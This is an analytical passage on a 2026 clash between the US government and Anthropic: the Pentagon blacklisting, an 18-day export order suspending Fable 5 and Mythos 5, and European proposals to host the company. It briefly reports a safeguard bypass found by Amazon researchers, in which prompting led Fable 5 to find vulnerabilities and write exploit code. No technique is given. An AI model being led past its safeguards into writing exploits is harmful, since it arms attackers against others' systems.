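American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its limits on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

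These details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion under another law. That exclusion covers only the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

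The blacklisting didn't require Anthropic to change how it trained its models or sold them to other customers, so it wasn't a security mandate. Moving abroad wouldn't have won back the Pentagon's business. But Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act supports Woodruff's view that the government would block an exit, since officials who considered forcing Anthropic to work for them would probably not have let it leave.

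### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

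The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June the department sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

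### The legal basis and the lawsuit

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular customers in China. Lawyers called this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

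According to Mayer Brown, the letter gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown thought there was some factual basis for that worry, given the models' reported ability to assist in cyberattacks. But it found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require licences for people from all countries, including allies such as Canada.

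The order also controlled a model itself, whereas earlier rules had covered only weights or source code. It treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had previously said it was not one.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. The company, an Anthropic customer, had built its platform around Fable 5, and it argued that the department had exceeded its legal powers (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)). The government withdrew the order a week later, leaving little for the judge to cancel. No ruling has become public, so it is still unclear whether the department can require a licence merely to use a model.

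### What Anthropic said

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that the company would comply but disagreed, calling the order a misunderstanding. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

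Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to some future models, compute for government testing, and staff to work alongside the government's evaluators. Neither of its two public statements on the order mentions moving abroad. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

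### The German and Austrian proposals

The first proposal to bring Anthropic to Europe came from Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesperson for Germany's Social Democrats, the junior partner in the governing coalition. In March he wrote to the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission with three suggestions, which DW summarised:

- Europe would offer Anthropic a base in a major city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich.
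- European investors, including public pension funds, would put money into the company.
- The Commission and leading European governments would guarantee to work with it in future.

DW's summary mentions no sum of money, data centres or timetable. Daniel Abbou, the head of a German AI industry association, called the idea "very, very nice" but unrealistic, because Anthropic depended on American investors and cloud companies. He preferred a joint research laboratory in Europe, which might stop some European researchers from leaving for the United States. Mieves himself thought his plan was unlikely to work and said he had made it to get Europeans to think bigger.

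Austria's proposal was more official but even vaguer. In late June its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the Commission to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values. According to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026), he could have meant a European subsidiary, a commitment to keep data in Europe, a shareholding or a looser arrangement.

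None of these would have restored European access to the two models. The order required a licence to send them anywhere abroad, so a subsidiary in Vienna or a data centre in Frankfurt would have needed one too. A European shareholding would have brought in money, which Anthropic could easily raise elsewhere. Market access was an odd offer, because Europe hadn't closed its market to Anthropic. To escape a similar order, Anthropic would have had to develop its next models in Europe, which lacks the compute. Even then, it would have depended on American-designed chips.

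The Commission had not publicly answered the letter when The Next Web reported on it, a day before Washington lifted the order. In *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*, The Decoder considered the Commission unlikely to act. It also doubted that Anthropic would accept, because the company is patriotic and the Trump administration might retaliate.

Leicht had warned in March that a public European offer would force Anthropic to refuse loudly, but that doesn't seem to have happened. DW contacted the company repeatedly about the German proposal and got no answer in time for publication, and Anthropic didn't immediately reply when Reuters asked about the Austrian one (Aaj News' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026)). Anthropic could apparently ignore the offers because they were so unlikely to succeed.

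### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic went ahead with its plans to sell shares in New York. It had filed confidentially for a listing shortly before the order, when investors valued it at $965 billion. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might deter some investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, still describes a Delaware company with its main office in San Francisco. Its shares opened 34% above the offer price when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors might have paid more without the dispute, but Anthropic could still raise money in the US.

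According to the registration statement, a special class of shares gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. If the founders had wanted to move Anthropic's legal domicile, other shareholders couldn't easily have outvoted them, though they could have sold their shares. Anthropic is also legally required to weigh its public mission against profit. It could therefore leave for reasons of principle more easily than most listed companies, which makes its decision to stay somewhat more informative.

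Anthropic's enormous compute contracts, mostly with American suppliers, would also be a strange choice for a company that was trying to escape American control.

Anthropic also expanded abroad in October, when it opened an office in Singapore, its fifth in the Asia-Pacific region, and signed an agreement with the government there on AI safety and testing. It announced no budget or staff numbers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). OpenAI had made a larger commitment to Singapore in May, before the order, of about $235 million and roughly 200 jobs for its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States. Developers evidently had commercial reasons to expand there anyway, so Anthropic's new office is poor evidence that the order pushed work abroad.

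### How foreign governments reacted

The shutdown alarmed foreign politicians. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected many of their reactions. A British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool its compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Others called for more support for Mistral.

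Government actions prompted by the order are harder to find. The EU's main plan for reducing its dependence on foreign technology came out on 3 June, nine days before the letter. It includes a proposed law to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and aims for about $490 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. That averages about $49 billion a year, well below Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027. The Commission hadn't settled where the money would come from. Under the proposed rules, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

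Four days after the order, Mistral was reported to be in talks to raise $3.5 billion. The talks had probably begun before the order, so the order probably didn't cause them, though it may have made support for European AI easier to win.

### How customers reacted

The Pentagon offers the best evidence of how quickly a large customer can switch AI suppliers. By mid-June, less than four months after deciding to stop using Claude, it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. That work presumably went to other American suppliers, so the switch didn't send AI development abroad. But a European bank that lost confidence in American suppliers might be able to switch about as fast.

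Choosing a new supplier would be harder for the bank. Another American developer could receive the same kind of order, and the US government had already asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The bank could instead run a Chinese model on its own machines, an option The Decoder discusses. This would protect it from a sudden shutdown, but the bank would depend on Chinese developers for better versions, and they might stop releasing them or change the licence.

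Anthropic's accounts don't suggest that many customers left. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the quarter that included the shutdown and a loss in the next. Rijo attributes the loss to $5 billion of short-term compute, which a company losing customers would hardly need. The accounts can't show how much more Anthropic would have sold without the order.

Chinese models also limited what the order could achieve. Anthropic tested older models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, with the technique from Amazon's report. Kimi found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same code for exploiting one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, foreigners barred from Fable 5 could do the same with a Chinese model, and leakage for this technique was close to 100%. Leakage would have been much lower for the full abilities of Mythos 5, which the company said was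 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

### How well the episode tests each view

Anthropic's decision to stay is weak evidence against the view that burdensome rules drive developers out, because the order ended long before the company could have replaced its data centres with ones abroad. Foreign staff also had little reason to emigrate over a restriction that lasted 18 days, though some might have lost their jobs if it had been permanent.

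The order also cost Anthropic little compared with moving. If the two models would have brought in a fifth of its revenue, at the later rate of $68 billion a year, losing them for 18 days cost about $670 million. The imaginary developer in the break-even example would leave only if rules cost it more than $3.75 billion a year, so it would have to expect five or six such orders every year. This estimate still overstates the incentive to leave, since many customers probably used Anthropic's older models in the meantime.

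The order applied only to Anthropic and let its American rivals carry on, which gave the company an unusually strong reason to leave. It also gave Anthropic a good reason to wait, because a company can often settle a dispute about one product by fixing the product and talking to officials, as Anthropic did. That approach would not work against a law that applied to every developer.

The episode fits Woodruff's and Leicht's view that frontier developers will stay, but it doesn't show whether the government would block an exit, because Anthropic never tried to leave. It does show that officials can impose a worldwide restriction within days of a product launch, without publishing their reasons or asking Congress.

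The case for displacement is stronger, and Anthropic has made part of it to investors. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar export controls could return, last longer or cover other models. It also warned that stricter rules in the West could help competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows only that Anthropic considered the danger worth mentioning.

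Foreign customers now know that the US government can switch off an American model overnight, and lifting the order didn't change that. A company choosing an AI supplier for the next ten years may accept a slightly worse model to avoid that risk. There have been many speeches about this, but there is little data so far.

The episode provides the least evidence on whether countries can coordinate their rules. The Commission held talks with Washington about restoring European access, but the US government ended the order after working with Anthropic on the company's safeguards. The club that Heim and colleagues proposed would exempt allies in return for better security, but the United States didn't offer its allies those terms. A British hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency faced the same licence requirement, so allied governments couldn't have kept their access by adopting stricter rules.
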